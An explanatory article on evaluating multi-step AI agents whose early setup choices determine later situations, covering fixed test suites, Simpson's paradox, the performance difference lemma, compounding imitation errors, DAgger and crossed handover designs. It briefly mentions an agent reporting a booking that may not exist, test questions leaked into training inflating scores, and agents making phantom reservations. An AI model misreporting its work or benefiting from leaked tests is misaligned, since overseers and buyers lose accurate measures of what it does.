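# Evaluating agents whose earlier choices determine which situations they later face

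## Why an agent's own choices decide what it is tested on

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps and chooses each step based on what happened before. Most current agents are a large language model plus software that lets the model search the web, run code, edit files or write to customers. Developers evaluate an agent before release to learn how often it will succeed or do harm, and buyers use the resulting scores to choose between agents.

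A common method is the fixed test suite, a set of situations that evaluators choose in advance and give to every agent. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, describes these suites as collections of tasks, prompts or conversations that teams often use as a baseline because they are inexpensive and simple to run. In real use, however, an agent's earlier choices affect which situations it faces later. An agent that works carelessly for the first ten minutes may spend the next hour repairing the damage, while a careful agent never has to make those repairs. A suite that puts both agents in the same situations can therefore rank them in the wrong order, and making the suite larger does not help.

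### Policies, states and runs

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from rewards. Sutton and Barto (2018) explain it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their widely used textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A run, called a trajectory in the technical literature, is one complete sequence of states and actions. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in a run. The policy, π, is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far.

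By the textbook's definition, a state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, so it includes whatever the agent's earlier actions left behind, such as a deleted file, a half-finished plan, or a customer waiting for a call. For a language model that only writes text, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, so every word the model writes becomes part of the situation in which it picks the next one. An agent with tools also changes things outside the text. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI company Anthropic, therefore separates the transcript of a run from the outcome. For example, a booking agent may finish by reporting that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

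The textbook gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. With a full battery, it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. Searching finds more cans but drains the battery. If the robot keeps searching on a low battery, it may run out of power and need rescuing, which subtracts the reward for three cans. Two robots with the same motors and sensors will therefore spend different shares of the day on a low battery, depending only on how readily each one searches. A policy's state distribution is the share of time it spends in each state when it chooses the actions.

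Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, write these definitions out for language-model agents. In their example the agent shops in WebShop, a simulated online store. It reads the current page together with everything that came before, issues a text command such as a search or a click, and receives the next page and a reward. Apart from a factor for what the agent can observe of each state, the probability that policy π produces a particular run τ is

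p(τ | π) = μ(s₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

where μ gives the chance of each starting state, h is what the agent has seen up to that step, a is its action, and P is the chance that the environment moves from one state to the next. All agents share μ and P. Only the π terms differ between them, but a different action at step one changes which states can follow at step two, and so on to the end of the run. The value of the policy is the expected total reward over the runs that π itself produces:

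J(π) = Σ p(τ | π) × R(τ)

The sum goes over all possible runs, and R(τ) is the total reward in run τ. (Liu and colleagues also allow for a discount on later rewards, which the plain total leaves out.)

There is a second way to write the same quantity, and it makes the trouble with fixed suites easier to see. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use it for costs; with rewards in their place it reads

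J(π) = T × Σ d(s | π) × r(s, π)

Here the sum is over states, d(s | π) is the state distribution, and r(s, π) is the average reward that the policy earns per step in state s. The policy affects both how much reward the agent earns in a state and how often it gets there. A fixed suite keeps r(s, π) but replaces d(s | π) with weights that are the same for every agent. Ross and his coauthors point out that when the environment's workings are unknown and complex, nobody can compute the right weights, d(s | π), and the only way to sample from this distribution is to run the policy.

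### Setup decisions

Some actions shift the state distribution much more than others. A setup decision is an early choice, such as a tool, a plan, a stored note or a commitment, that changes which states come later. For example, if an agent backs up a server before changing its configuration, it can recover from a faulty change in a few minutes by restoring files, but without the backup the same change may lose data. A programming agent that picks a library nobody maintains any more will run into version conflicts that a more conventional choice would have avoided. An agent that promises a customer delivery on Friday will later have a deadline to meet.

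In each of these cases, the decision looks like neither a success nor a failure at the time. The backup takes extra time and produces nothing the user asked for, so a grader who looks only at that step has little reason to give it credit.

### A worked example

Suppose two agents, A and B, maintain servers. In each run, the agent's setup leads either to a calm situation, where the change has gone through and some tidying remains, or to a crisis, where the site is down. A succeeds in 95% of calm cases and 60% of crises, while B succeeds in 90% and 40%. A is better in both situations, but it tends to skip precautions during setup, and half of its runs lead to a crisis, compared with a tenth of B's.

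Take a fixed suite in which a share w of the cases are crises. A's lead over B, in percentage points, is

5 × (1 − w) + 20 × w = 5 + 15w

which is never less than 5 and never more than 20. There is no choice of w that puts B ahead. An evaluator could add thousands of cases, or match the proportion of crises to last year's incident log, and A would still come out on top. The table gives both agents' success rates in each situation and under the two mixtures that their setups produce.

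| | Calm | Crisis | A's mixture (half crises) | B's mixture (one tenth crises) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 91.5% |
| Agent B | 90% | 40% | 65% | 85% |

A scores higher than B in every column. But users see each agent only on its own mixture of situations, where A succeeds in 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5% of its runs and B in 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85%. The order reverses because each agent's own choices determine how often it faces each situation.

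This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Statisticians often advise trusting the comparison within groups. For example, a hospital that admits sicker patients than its neighbour may have a worse overall survival rate and still treat every kind of patient better. The hospital did not make its patients sick, so a fair comparison holds severity constant. Agent A, however, caused its own crises, and holding them constant removes part of what A does. The combined figure is therefore the right one for deciding which agent to install.

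The ranking reverses only if the difference in setups is large enough to outweigh the candidate's lead on shared situations. If B is the agent now in use and A is the candidate, A leads by 6.5 points on B's mixture. A's own setup leads to 40 more crises per hundred runs, and each crisis lowers A's chance of success by 35 points, so its overall success rate falls by 14 points. This leaves A 7.5 points behind B. If A's setup led to a crisis in fewer than about 29% of runs, A would be the better choice in real use too. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, proves a general version of this for chat systems. The rankings on shared prompts and in real use are guaranteed to agree if the candidate's lead on shared prompts is large enough relative to how far it shifts the mixture of prompts and how unevenly it performs across them. A platform can estimate all three quantities before a live trial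 and then judge whether the fixed suite is enough.

Li constructed an example, not measured on real users, in which a model's outputs change what users ask for next. Two models draft emails for 100 users each, and each produces a usable draft for 90 of them. The newer model writes 80 excellent drafts and the older one writes 10, and users who receive an excellent draft come back with a more delicate request. The newer model succeeds on 70% of these difficult requests and the older one on 30%. Yet over two rounds the newer model has the lower success rate, 81.1% against 86.65%, because most of its returning users bring it difficult work.

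A harder request is a sign of trust, whereas a crisis on a server is bad in itself, so it would be odd to conclude that the older model is better. J(π) is only as good a measure as the reward it uses. A platform that counts usable drafts and ignores what they were for will favor the model that people trust with less demanding work. Li therefore recommends that platforms report the mix of requests and the success rate on each type alongside the total.

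### What a fixed suite does measure

The 95% and 60% figures are still useful. They describe how well an agent handles a given situation, and the suite measures this cleanly because it gives both agents the same cases. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares such tests to a wind tunnel, where engineers can compare two wings because they control the airflow, but the results may not hold under other conditions. The suite does not measure which situations each agent's choices would lead to.

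Developers need the separate figures to see how to improve an agent. A developer who knew only the totals would install B and stop. The full table shows that combining B's precautions with A's repair skills would succeed in 91.5% of runs, provided that the crises B fails to prevent resemble those in the suite. They may not, because "crisis" is a coarse label that covers both outages with a backup available and outages without one.

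Live runs also provide little evidence about situations the agent rarely reaches. In a hundred runs, B meets about ten crises, too few to estimate its success rate in them precisely. Zhu and Chang (2026) point out in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* that evaluators cannot tell whether the component controlling a state works properly if the policy never visits that state. In their simulation, 17 of 72 combinations of policy component and demand level drew too little traffic for the evaluators to score.

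When the right setup decision is obvious, the evaluator can include it in the test suite and mark the agent down for a mistake such as skipping the backup. Otherwise, the grader has to know how much the backup is worth, which depends on how well the same agent copes later. Agent A loses 35 points in a crisis and agent B loses 50, so the same precaution is worth more to B.

An agent's precautions can come from the model or from its surrounding software, and engineers test the two together, as Anthropic notes. If the software takes a backup before every change, the precaution remains when the model is replaced. But if the model decides whether to take a backup, replacing it may change how often crises occur, and engineers can't infer the new value of w from the old one.

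### Changes from outside, and leaked questions

Test conditions and real conditions can also come to differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, separate these changes from the ones a system causes by asking whether the change would have happened without the system. A program trained on summer data to predict car crashes will face snowy roads in winter whatever it predicts, but if it warns drivers of a collision and so prevents it, it has changed its own data. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave a formal theory of this second effect, with examples such as traffic forecasts that alter the traffic. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes shifts the agent doesn't cause, such as when the experimenters move its starting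 position or set the obstacles in motion in a small grid world.

An evaluator can update a fixed test suite for an outside change, such as the arrival of winter, by adding winter roads and reweighting the situations, and the same new weights work for every agent. But no single set of weights works for all agents when each agent's own choices change which situations it faces.

Most real cases mix the two. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the mixture as

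D(θ) with weight 1 − α, plus P with weight α

where D(θ) is the data that the deployed system θ brings about and P is what the outside world supplies regardless. Applied to the servers, this gives a result that may surprise. Suppose that power failures force a crisis in a share α of runs, whatever the agent did, and that the agent's own setup governs the rest. With α at one half, A succeeds in 68.75% of runs and B in 62.5%. B's caution pays only while outside events account for less than about 27% of runs; beyond that, skill in a crisis matters more than avoiding one.

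Other people make the division harder to draw because they respond to the agent. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine booking agents that make phantom restaurant reservations until the restaurants start to overbook. The restaurants do the overbooking, but they would not have done it without the agents, so by Krueger and colleagues' test the agents caused this change.

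Leaked test questions are a separate problem. If a model saw a suite's questions or answers during training, its scores overstate its skill. For example, A's true figure in a crisis might be 45% rather than 60%. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) recommends private or refreshed test suites and held-out environments, among other defences. Fresh questions would correct the 60% figure, but the evaluator still wouldn't know how often A causes a crisis.

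Evaluators can bring the agent's choice of situations into a test in several ways. The most direct is closed-loop testing, in which the agent's actions change what comes next, while open-loop testing scores single decisions in recorded situations. Where live runs are too slow or too dangerous, analysts can estimate a new agent's results from another agent's records and run extra trials in situations those records rarely cover. Benchmark designers can build simulated worlds that an agent plays through from start to finish. Evaluators can also borrow methods from strategy games, where moves have long been judged by what follows from them.

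## How tools, plans and records made early shape the rest of a run

A setup decision affects later states only if something carries its effects forward. For a software agent, this may be the code it has written, the plan it is following, its notes, its own earlier text (which is part of its state), the time and money it has spent, or a promise that someone is relying on. Some of these are easier to undo than others. An agent can rewrite a plan in seconds, but it can't get back four hours of computing time.

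### Code and working files

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 36 programming problems whose requirements arrive in stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python's rules into the first version has to rewrite much of it twice, whereas one that starts with a general design only has to extend it. The instructions describe what the program must do, and the agent chooses its internal structure. Each stage starts with a blank conversation and only the working folder carries over, so early decisions can affect later stages only through the files.

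None of the 15 models completed a problem from start to finish. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages. This measure is strict because each stage repeats the tests from earlier stages, so one old mistake is enough to fail it. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of stages when only the tests for new requirements were counted. The researchers also measured the share of each program's complexity in functions that were already complicated. It rose in 77% of runs, but less often and by smaller amounts in 473 open-source projects. When the researchers asked for cleaner code, the agents wrote a better first version, but its quality then declined just as fast.

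Later stages also require more, so falling scores don't prove that the early design was at fault. Orlanski and colleagues never replace the agent's code with a reference solution between stages, because later problems would then no longer depend on the agent's early decisions. An evaluator could measure this effect by replacing the code in half of the runs and comparing scores at the same stage. The difference would show how much the agent's own earlier code had lowered its score.

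Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, found a similar build-up in data analysis. Their 68 tasks contain about 33 requests each, and the agent answers them in one notebook that keeps its tables and variables between requests. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Among the failures specific to long tasks, the most common was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result. The agents also took fewer steps per request as the task went on, which left fewer chances to notice an old mistake. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of where agents break down, describes the same problem with plans and stored hypotheses. The agent reuses them in later steps as if they were correct, and makes local repairs instead of going back to check its assumptions.

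### Plans

An agent can also stay with a plan when nothing physical stops it from changing course. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 runs in which an agent had ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model's score on a given test. The agent could train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), train only a small add-on to the model, or use reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The researchers counted a change of strategy when the agent changed the training method, the data source or the sequence of training stages, but not when it changed only the learning rate.

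The agents started training in 900 of these runs. They changed strategy between consecutive training jobs in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%). The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Where the researchers could identify it, Anthropic's Claude Code began by fine-tuning the whole model in 71.9% of runs, while OpenAI's Codex CLI began with the small add-on in 89.5%.

The 2.1% may be somewhat too low, because the researchers could trace the source of the data in fewer than half of the relevant training jobs. A low rate is also fine if the first strategy is good. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, it clearly wasn't, because final scores stayed close to zero, but no agent changed strategy in more than 10.6% of pairs there either.

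To test whether the agents only lacked information, Lim and colleagues gave Claude Code a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent that reviewed its results. Scores rose considerably. But in three runs the researchers examined closely, Claude Code adopted all 22 suggestions that fitted its current strategy and none of the 21 that called for a different one. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the reviewing agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 rounds. Claude Code wrote the scripts for it but never ran them, and trained 14 variants of supervised fine-tuning instead.

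Choosing well at the outset is hard. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found that models chose less accurately at forks in long tasks when the consequences lay further ahead. More thinking time hardly helped. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it by 2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models reasoned longest about the hardest forks, which suggests that they recognized the difficulty but lacked evidence that would only appear later in the task.

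### Notes, spent resources and promises

Notes preserve information the agent would otherwise lose track of, but the agent may not act on them. In one of the HumanEval runs, the journal recorded that fine-tuning had reached a plateau, but the agent kept fine-tuning. A wrong note can do more damage than an ignored one because the agent may build on it for hours. A stored skill can also carry an unsafe habit into later tasks.

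The resources an agent has used limit what it can do next, whether or not it remembers using them. In one AIME run, the first training stage took four of the ten hours, and the model still solved none of the problems. In a branch of that run, a training job was still occupying the processors when the agent planned its next one. The agent judged that another full training job would not fit, so it trained a small add-on instead. A log of the run would show a change of method, but the cause was a shortage of hardware, not the test results.

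When an agent makes a promise, other people may plan around it. If it promises delivery on Friday, the customer may book a fitter for that day, and correcting the date then causes more trouble than it would have at first. Direct experiments on such promises are scarce. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker kind of commitment. Models answered the last question in a conversation about a short text after another model had answered the earlier ones. The text was still available, but the models sometimes stayed consistent with the earlier answers instead of checking it again. Nobody was relying on those answers, so the experiment can't show how firmly an agent would hold to a promise, or how well it would handle breaking one.

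### The agent's own text

Even without files or plans, a model's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with simple addition in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then sent it one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so planted errors did not automatically make later answers wrong.

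Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Larger models handled long conversations better, and the largest ones, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, were almost perfect when the history contained no errors. But despite their size, all three did worse when the history contained errors.

The models that escaped this effect were the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training may have made the models less prone to continue whatever pattern they see, or each turn may start fresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Neither did asking models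 to check their previous total, which also used up the context sooner. Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on anything older.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied the same question with an even easier task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a list of records and numbered each one. Without intervention, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed a single number in the model's history to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

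In the running-total experiment, old errors led to new ones, whereas in the numbering task the model kept counting correctly from a wrong number, roughly as its instructions required. The second problem is easier to repair if the correct value is available from outside the model, and Serval supplied it himself. He also found that a block of irrelevant text before each message led to numbering errors in all 20 runs of 400 steps. In a follow-up with 200-step runs, 15 of 20 went wrong with the irrelevant text alone, and none did when an exact reminder of the count followed it each time. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. In 5 of the 15 runs where Serval could judge the result, the count never recovered.

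How much this matters in realistic work is less certain. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like a model repeating or building on its own mistakes. They had no error-free histories to compare these runs with, so the figures don't establish that the earlier text caused the failures. Thinking also doesn't protect against the other routes, because a model that pays no attention to its earlier wording still has to work with the code it wrote.

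### What the first ten steps predict

If early choices matter this much, the start of a run should help predict how it ends. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) looked for this relationship in 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents, nearly all of which attempted the same 500 software repairs. Some agents read the code first, while others started editing immediately. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of +0.68), and those that spent a larger share of their first ten steps on edits solved fewer (−0.78).

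Each of these correlations is across 19 agents. The records contain only one attempt per agent and task, so it isn't possible to compare a good and a bad opening by the same agent on the same task. Something else could therefore explain both the opening and the result.

Task difficulty might explain both a poor opening and a failure. In the same records, it distorted the relationship between run length and success. For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were between 14% and 112% longer than successful ones, because hard tasks take more steps and end in failure more often. This difference is therefore not evidence that agents fail because they wander. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6.

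Task difficulty is a less likely explanation for the openings. Mehtiyev and Assunção plotted some agents' openings against the size of the required repair, and those agents began in much the same way on small and large repairs. One always edited immediately, and another waited more than nine steps before editing on every task. The strength of the underlying language model is a more likely cause. Within one software framework, replacing the model changed the success rate by as much as 51.5 points, whereas changing the framework around Claude 4 Sonnet changed it by 3.8. A strong model may both read first and write better repairs, in which case forcing a weak model to read first might achieve little.

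Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could save computing time by stopping runs early when they begin with premature edits. But if an agent opens every run the same way, the monitor would mostly identify which agent is running, and would do little to predict which of that agent's runs will fail.

### Changing the opening

Lim and colleagues tested whether an agent's initial plan affects the rest of a run by changing the plan and leaving everything else alone. On AIME 2025, a human reviewed the agent's plan before training began. The agent had proposed supervised fine-tuning, and the reviewer told it to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning instead. The agent did this competently, and even dropped a preparatory stage that it found unnecessary. It then stuck with the new strategy just as it had stuck with its own. The runs reached their best scores early and most later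 training jobs scored zero, but the agent kept adjusting the same few settings without going back to its best version.

The researchers also took one finished run for each of three tests, returned to a saved point in the middle, and let the agent continue from there under new instructions. In one branch, they told the agent to switch to a named strategy that included reinforcement learning. In another, they only asked it to reconsider its current strategy.

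| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original continuation | 47.76% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Asked to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch | 65.20% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept using supervised fine-tuning every time. When they told it to switch, it did better on all three tests. It gained 17.44 points on GSM8K, although the GSM8K score it got when only asked to reconsider comes from 150 problems, not the full test. The AIME difference is too small to mean much.

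These branches start from an identical state, so task difficulty and model strength can't explain the gap. But there was only one run per test, and the researchers chose the branching points and new strategies after seeing how the runs turned out, so they knew that fine-tuning had stalled. The result shows that a better route was available to the agent, but not how often a switch would help. When agents changed their training method unprompted, the results were mixed, and 15 of the 35 changes were returns to supervised fine-tuning.

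### Resetting the state

A second approach is to remove what the agent has built up and see whether it does better without it. In their data-analysis tasks with GPT-5.4, Xu and colleagues cleared the notebook once during each task but kept the conversation, so the agent could rebuild its tables from the record of what it had done. They compared its accuracy on the remaining requests with its accuracy on the same requests in an undisturbed run.

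The reset helped slightly where the undisturbed run had answered fewer than 70% of these requests correctly, but hurt substantially where it had answered more than 70% correctly. The researchers' explanation is that clearing the notebook removes hidden errors from a bad state and useful work from a good one.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the reset did nothing. The researchers sorted the tasks by their score in the undisturbed run and then measured the gain against that same score. Tasks that scored low partly through bad luck tend to do better on any second attempt, and tasks that scored high through good luck tend to do worse, an effect called regression to the mean. A second undisturbed run of each task would show how much of the difference this effect explains. The researchers also based the timing of the reset partly on the undisturbed score, which makes the groups harder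 to compare.

### Letting each agent continue from the other's setup

In a crossed design, every agent continues from every agent's setup, including its own. This separates the value of an agent's setup from that of its later work. The table shows invented results for two coding agents: Reader, which starts by reading, and Patcher, which starts by editing. After ten steps, the experimenter either lets the agent continue or hands its work to the other agent.

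| Invented success rates | Reader finishes | Patcher finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's first ten steps | 70% | 50% |
| Patcher's first ten steps | 60% | 30% |

Ordinary records contain only the 70% and the 30%, because each agent normally finishes what it started. Those two figures would not change if the opening made no difference and Reader were simply the better programmer, but both rows would then show 70% and 30%. In the invented results, Reader's opening raises Patcher's success rate by 20 points, and Patcher's opening lowers Reader's by 10. On average, the opening accounts for 15 of the 40 points between the two agents and the later work for the other 25. The opening matters more to the weaker agent, just as the backup helped agent B more in the server example.

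Khraishi and colleagues used a design of this kind to test nine models in conversations. One model wrote every turn but the last (the prefix), and another wrote the final turn. On Multi-IF, a test in which each of three turns adds requirements such as a keyword or a length limit, GPT-5-nano's success rate was 13 points higher after a prefix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly 8 points worse after a prefix by GPT-5-nano than after its own. Of the 72 mixed pairings, 18 differed from the second model's baseline at the 95% confidence level, where chance alone would produce about four. The score also depends on how well the first model met the earlier requirements, so the 13-point gain doesn't come entirely from a change in GPT-5-nano's behavior.

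The researchers then split the effect of each pairing into parts:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε

Here Δ(A→B) is the change in model B's score when it continues from A's prefix instead of its own, and μ is the average change over all mixed pairings. The term α(A) is the influence of A's prefixes on other models, β(B) is B's general response to prefixes it did not write, and ε is the effect specific to the pair. The first three terms explained 74% of the variation on Multi-IF and 70% on CoQA, the test with questions about a short text. A model's influence on others was fairly similar on the two tests, with a correlation of about 0.6, but its response to others' prefixes had a correlation of only about 0.2. An evaluator might therefore be able to learn from one kind of task which models write prefixes that help others, but would have to measure again on other kinds how well a given model continues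 from those prefixes.

These were short conversations in which the second model wrote a single turn. With full agents, the experimenter has to hand over files, notes and unfinished jobs as well as text. The second agent may need time to learn unfamiliar code, and it may notice that it did not write the text it is continuing. A useful control is to hand Reader's work to a fresh copy of Reader. If the copy does worse than the original would have by continuing, the handover caused the difference, and the experimenter can account for it before attributing a result to any agent's first ten steps.

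## Why scores on recorded situations do not predict whole runs

The crossed design, which hands one agent's unfinished work to another, takes many live runs. Testing on recorded situations takes far fewer resources. An evaluator takes a log of a person or an older agent, stops it at some step, asks the new agent what it would do next, and compares the answer with a reference. Nobody has to carry out the action, so the test is quick, safe and easy to repeat. But the new agent only sees states that someone else's choices led to. Reinforcement learning researchers worked out more than twenty years ago how much this can distort a comparison.

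### The performance difference lemma

Suppose a new policy π′ may replace the current policy π. Let V(s) be the expected total reward from state s to the end of the run under π. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. The advantage of the action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It is positive if taking a and then following π has a higher expected reward than following π from s onward.

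Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used advantages to compare the two policies. For runs of T steps, their performance difference lemma is

J(π′) − J(π) = T × Σ d(s | π′) × A(s, π′)

The left side is the gain from replacing the old policy. On the right, A(s, π′) is the average advantage of the actions the new policy picks in state s, and d(s | π′) is the new policy's state distribution. The state must include the number of steps left. Kakade and Langford's version discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step and has 1/(1 − γ) in place of T. The gain therefore depends on how good the new policy's actions are in the states it visits, whereas a test on the old policy's records uses the old policy's state distribution, d(s | π).

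Ross and colleagues prove the version of the formula for runs of fixed length by considering runs in which the new policy acts for the first k steps and the old policy acts for the rest. Raising k by one changes which policy acts at a single step, in a state that the new policy has reached, and the old policy still acts at every later step. The expected reward therefore changes by the new policy's average advantage at that step. Raising k from 0 to T replaces the old policy completely, and adding up the T changes gives the formula.

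In the server example, B is the agent in use and A is the candidate. A's setup leads to a crisis in half of all runs. If B took over after that setup, it would succeed in 65% of runs instead of its usual 85%, so A's setup has an advantage of −20 points. In the later work, A is 5 points better than B in calm cases and 20 points better in a crisis.

| States used as weights | Setup | Later work | A's lead over B |
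|---|---|---|---|
| A's own states | −20 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5 | −7.5 |
| B's states | −20 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 | −13.5 |
| B's states, setup not scored | – | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Only the first row gives the true difference. The last row, the fixed suite, favors the wrong agent. The middle row is a more careful test on B's records, in which the evaluator also scores the setup by how well B would have coped with it. This test picks the right agent but makes A look nearly twice as bad as it is, because A's skill in a crisis counts only in the tenth of cases where B faces one.

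### How a small mistake rate grows over a run

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert from records of the expert at work. Developers can test it on further records by measuring its mistake rate, which is how often it picks a different action from the expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the harm from these mistakes can grow with the square of the run's length.

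The argument is short. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is a wasted step. Until its first mistake, the learner does what the expert would do, so it meets the same states and the recorded mistake rate applies. Over T steps, the chance of a first mistake is therefore at most Tε. After that mistake, the learner may be in a state that the expert never reached, and the records contain no evidence about how it will behave there. At worst it wastes every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. Multiplying the two gives

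J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is now the total cost of a run and π* is the expert.

A learner with a mistake rate of 0.001 on the expert's states scores 99.9% and makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per 100-step run. If one mistake makes it fail every later step, about 9.5% of its own runs go wrong, and each of those loses about 51 steps on average. The average loss over all runs is about 4.9 steps. The bound is higher, at 10 steps, because it allows for mistakes that cluster at the start of a run. In runs of 1,000 steps, the expected number of mistakes on the expert's states rises tenfold, to 1, but the average loss on the learner's own runs rises about 75-fold, to 368 steps.

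Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which losses do grow this fast. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. If it gets 1 item in 1,000 wrong when given the correct previous item, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 wrong items in a sequence of 100 when the program works from its own output. Language models also made more mistakes after Sinha and colleagues planted errors in their history, so their mistake rate on clean records can similarly understate their mistake rate over a whole run.

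*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how a self-driving car can do well on recorded drives but fail on the road. A human driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a while, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. A car that learns to repeat the previous action does well on recorded drives, where that action always comes from the human. On the road, the previous action is the car's own. If it brakes once by mistake, the learned rule makes it brake again, and it may stay stopped at a green light.

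### DAgger and labels on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to train learners on the states they will actually reach. First, an expert does the task, and the learner trains on the records. Then the learner does the task, and the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labeled states to the earlier data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats the process with the retrained learner. After the last round, the developer keeps the version that does best in validation.

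One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A learner trained only on a human's laps did not fall less often when given more of them. The laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, each round added about one lap of labels, or 1,000 data points, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

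In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Learners trained only on recordings of its play often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where the expert had never been. A learner trained with DAgger got stuck in the same places at first, but the expert then labeled those positions and the learner learned to get past them.

DAgger reduces the mistake rate on the learner's own states, which also changes the bound on its loss. Suppose the expert could take over after any single mistake and limit the damage to u steps. The learner's expected loss over a run of T steps is then at most uTε, where ε is now the mistake rate on the learner's own states. This follows from the performance difference lemma with the expert as the old policy, because the learner loses at most u where it disagrees with the expert and nothing where it agrees. If ε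 = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 3, the learner loses at most 0.3 steps per run on average, and this bound grows only in proportion to the run's length.

The method needs an expert who can label new states on demand. Spencer and colleagues point out that this is often impractical in robotics, where a person has to give fast, precise controls without feeling their effect. Labeling may be easier for software agents, because the expert can examine a saved state without time pressure.

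### When errors do not compound

A small u means that mistakes are recoverable. A web agent that opens the wrong page can usually go back, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't restore it. In the second case u may be as large as T, and labels on the learner's own states no longer improve the worst case. Recoverability here depends on what the expert could do after the mistake. A learner may still fail to recover from a mistake the expert could easily fix, which raises its mistake rate on its own states.

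Records can sometimes replace new labels. If the expert occasionally visited the states that the learner will reach, the records contain some evidence about how to act there. For each state, divide how often the learner visits it by how often the expert does, and let C be the largest of these ratios. (Such ratios are called importance weights, and analysts also use them to estimate one agent's results from another's records.) Spencer and colleagues proved that the loss is at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. With C = 5 and the same figures as before, the bound is 1.5 lost steps instead of 10. But if the learner reaches even one state that the expert never visited, C is infinite and only the T²ε bound applies.

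Spencer and colleagues also found that simple imitation did very well on common benchmarks. On those tasks the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly, so with enough data its mistake rate could fall almost to zero. They concluded that these benchmarks were so easy that they did not reproduce the compounding errors engineers see in real robots.

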